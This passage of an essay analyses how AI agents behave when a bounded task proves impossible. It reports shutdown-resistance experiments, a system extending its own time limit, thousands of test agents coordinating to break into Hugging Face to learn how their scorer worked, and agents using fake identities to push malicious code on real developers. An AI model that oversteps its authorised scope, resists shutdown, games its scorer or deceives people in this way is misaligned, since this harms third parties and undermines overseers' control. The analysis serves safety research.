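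The necessary idea may also connect subjects that no single system covers. A manager who had divided Erdős's unit distance problem among specialists in geometry would have excluded the number theory that settled it. Suppose there are 1,000 services, each expert in one subject, and a problem requires two subjects nobody has connected before. Trying all 499,500 pairs at $5 each would cost about $2.5 million. If the problem requires three subjects, trying all of the roughly 166 million combinations would cost more than $800 million. A model that covers all 1,000 subjects might find the connection without trying every combination.

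For problems like this, a general system is better suited to coming up with the idea, but its task can still be bounded. In OpenAI's October release, for example, a single prompt was reportedly enough for nearly every paper. If the whole idea fits within one attempt, a thousand attempts can run separately and a proof checker can pick out the successes. The ministry could likewise ask for a thousand theories of what causes its disease, but it would have to test them in the laboratory.

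## What present AI systems do when a hard task meets a limit

A bounded task can turn out to be impossible. The ministry's system might test every molecule it can afford and find none that passes all four safety tests. It could then report failure, keep trying until the money runs out, or look for a way round its limits. Several experiments and accidents show what real systems do in this position. Much of the evidence comes from tests of hacking ability in which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

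In 2024, the company Sakana AI reported an early case involving the AI Scientist, its system for running machine-learning experiments and writing papers about them. When an experiment ran too long, the system tried to extend its time limit instead of making its code faster. A single anecdote can't show how common such behaviour is, so later researchers ran controlled studies.

### Target levels and off switches

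Pihlakas and co-authors tested goals with a target level in *BioBlue* (2025). In some of their tasks, a language model had to keep a quantity near a set value over many steps, much as a body regulates its temperature. Too much was as bad as too little. The models often began well, but in some trials they later started increasing the quantity without limit and usually didn't recover. When they had several goals to balance, they sometimes ended up pursuing only one. In other trials they stayed on target to the end.

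A language model given a target level for some quantity doesn't reliably behave like a satisficer, even when it has shown that it understands the target. It may have an underlying tendency to maximise, or it may just be repeating its earlier actions, which fill more and more of the text it is reading. One could test which explanation is right by starting the quantity far above the target, so that the correct early actions are all reductions. A maximiser would eventually push the quantity up, while a model repeating its earlier actions would keep reducing it.

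Researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a different limit in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of short mathematics problems, and partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, the highest rate of resistance for any model and set of instructions was 97%. Clearer and more emphatic instructions to allow the shutdown generally reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it.

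*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but it reads most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the modest claim that some current systems resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model resisting shutdown to protect a set of mathematics problems is weak evidence for the stronger claim.

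The experiment also gave models two instructions that could conflict: to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. A model might interfere with the shutdown because it wrongly gave priority to finishing the problems. The effect of wording supports this reading, though it doesn't explain interference that continued after the researchers made the priority clear.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

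An AI system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this happens. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

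Suppose two systems are each told to spend exactly $100. One always spends $110, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other spends $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Its average is correct, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software faults and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This held even when the researchers compared answers to the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern. The longer answers to a question were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

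On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against MIRI's view that long, hard jobs require a fixed aim, but it is limited because the models date from 2025 and the researchers believe their tasks were scored without meaningful flaws. They expect that bias from a flawed training objective could come to dominate as models improve.

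Their measure also counts any rare behaviour as incoherent. Score a run as 1 if the system crosses a limit and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the probability of crossing. The squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2 + p(1-p)} = 1-p.$$

A system that crosses a limit in 8% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 92%. This figure reflects inconsistency from run to run. The system could still be very purposeful within a run, spending days on one elaborate plan each time it crosses the limit.

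### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure skill at exploiting software weaknesses. Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of text from a program using one specified weakness. The instructions stated that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the open internet.

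Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

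If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Participation was much higher among agents that had found the message board, where over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack joined in. The agents that didn't attack may not all have followed their instructions. The board was part of an internal software store, and the vast majority of the roughly 19 million other entries there also seemed related to cheating on cyber tasks.

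Impossible tasks were a large part of the reason agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. The agents that tried to cheat had usually been given one of these programs.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI detected interest in the scorer in 97 cases, and in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail. Earlier accounts had given a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging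 Face's datasets, and suggested that they might not have considered this cheating.

The agents had already worked out the hidden texts and could have received full marks by submitting them. They kept working instead because they weren't sure those answers would count. They believed that the scorer would also read a record of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI used no such check.

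At least one agent stopped despite this doubt. It considered a further experiment that would help only if its existing answer was wrong, which it thought less than 5% likely. It put the risk that the experiment would spoil its task at perhaps over 20%, so it dropped the experiment. The risk limited the agent's effort, although nobody had designed it to do so.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a high score. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances but would give the other agents useful information. Several of the agents running these experiments thought they had little left to lose. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

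In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another left some of Hugging Face's machines running because it thought interfering with them was too great an ethical risk, but it kept using its unauthorised access. A third asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when one objected. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did.

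Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the agents' point of view and could have misled the team. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests.

### What the test conditions explain

OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents ran without the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. It argues that those protections would have detected the attack as unsafe. Their absence helps explain why nothing stopped the agents for days, but not why the agents attempted the attack.

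The same report describes agents' attempts to reach the internet in May, during tasks unrelated to hacking tests. In one training task, which OpenAI hadn't meant to be impossible, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents without internet access. The agent reasoned at length, then tried and failed to gain access. A few days later, agents that needed a missing file of protein data began leaving requests for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

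This behaviour can therefore occur without a hacking test. Such a test probably makes the behaviour more likely, because it directs the agent's attention to weaknesses in software and requires skills that also work outside the test. A drug-discovery system that couldn't open a dataset would be in nearly the same position as the agent with the spreadsheet.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. Its agents had to attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

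AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, all in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
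| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are less certain than they look. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The 44 clean runs are only moderately reassuring, because if the other models crossed the limit 6.6% of the time, they would still produce 44 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty.

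In all 122 runs, no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately opened the route to the internet, whereas the agents at OpenAI had to get past a barrier to reach it.

AISI's explanations for the unsanctioned actions include the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

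It is unclear how the agents understood their situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent behind the most serious attempt reasoned that the software platform was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. If so, it believed its deception was part of an exercise. That makes its intention less alarming, but the volunteer was real and would have suffered the same harm.

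### More capable models and harder tasks

More capable models can find more ways to cross limits, but the evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed on whether they do so more often. OpenAI claims in Astra's system card that the newer model is better at staying within its authorised scope. In tests of web browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions or get round controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures from another comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

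Independent evaluations were less favourable. Socket, a software security company, reports that in some of them Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other programs depend on. Socket also complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut the claim of better behaviour. However, Astra's attempts are not enough to show that it is more willing than Sol to cross limits.

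Even a direct comparison of completed attacks could mislead, because completing an attack takes both an attempt and enough skill to succeed. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in half of their runs, and the stronger model succeeds in 80% of its attempts while the weaker succeeds in 20%. They would complete attacks in 40% and 10% of runs, and the difference would come entirely from ability. Measuring whether a model has become more willing to cross limits therefore requires counting all attempts, including failed ones.

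Size isn't a good predictor of this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that drove most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. What set it apart in Wijk and colleagues' description was its persistence. (Its large share of the attackers also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.)

The link with difficulty is stronger, since the spreadsheet case, the Hugging Face attack and some of AISI's runs involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. But most of this evidence comes from investigations that began because something had gone wrong. Agents that simply reported an impossible task would not have triggered an investigation, so we don't know what share of agents report the problem and stop there.

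### Three explanations

One explanation is that these systems have open-ended goals. The *BioBlue* trials come closest to direct evidence, because the models kept increasing a quantity after reaching its target. The ExploitGym agents fit this explanation less well. Their task had a clear end, and they kept working because they were unsure whether their answer would pass. A maximiser with a bounded goal can behave this way, so the case doesn't show that their goals were open-ended.

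Another possibility is that training has taught them to persist. Suppose a finished task earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. On an impossible task, honestly reporting failure earns 0, while going outside the limits in a way that fools the scorer one time in 50 earns 0.02 on average. Training therefore reinforces such attempts, however rarely they work.

Developers could give an honest report of failure a reward of 0.1, which would make it the better choice in this example. But a system trained this way would also give up when the permitted approaches had less than a 10% chance of success, as they do on many of the problems people most want AI to solve. Developers could avoid some of this loss of capability by rewarding such reports only on tasks they know to be impossible.

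The history of the Hugging Face attack supports this explanation. OpenAI says that the research model trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. If agents that used this access finished more tasks, training would have reinforced its use. OpenAI also lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. This evidence is circumstantial, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

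The third explanation is that the systems misread what they were allowed to do. This is plausible for AISI's runs, where the rules on internet use were vague, and for some of the shutdown trials. It does not explain the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents had clear instructions and often wrote that they were breaking them.

An experiment could separate the three by varying whether the task is solvable and how clearly the prompt states the limit:

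| Explanation | Solvable task, clear limit | Impossible task, clear limit | Impossible task, vague limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended goal | Crosses the limit when more effort would help | Crosses often | Crosses often |
| Learned persistence | Crosses rarely | Crosses often | Crosses often |
| Misread scope | Crosses rarely | Crosses rarely | Crosses often |

In the solvable version, the system should receive confirmation that its answer has passed. Otherwise a bounded maximiser that keeps checking would look the same as a system with an open-ended goal. The experimenters would also need to keep the runs separate, so that one agent's discoveries couldn't influence the next. They would then need to repeat the experiment with the normal safeguards on. Reliably telling a crossing rate of 8% from one of 2% would take about 200 runs of each version, so AISI's 122 runs, divided among seven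 models, are far too few.

Even then, an experiment on a finished model could show when it crosses limits but not how it came to do so. To test for learned persistence directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards for reporting failure, or examine a misbehaving model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. For the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues could read what the research model had written but could not run it again on a task it could solve.
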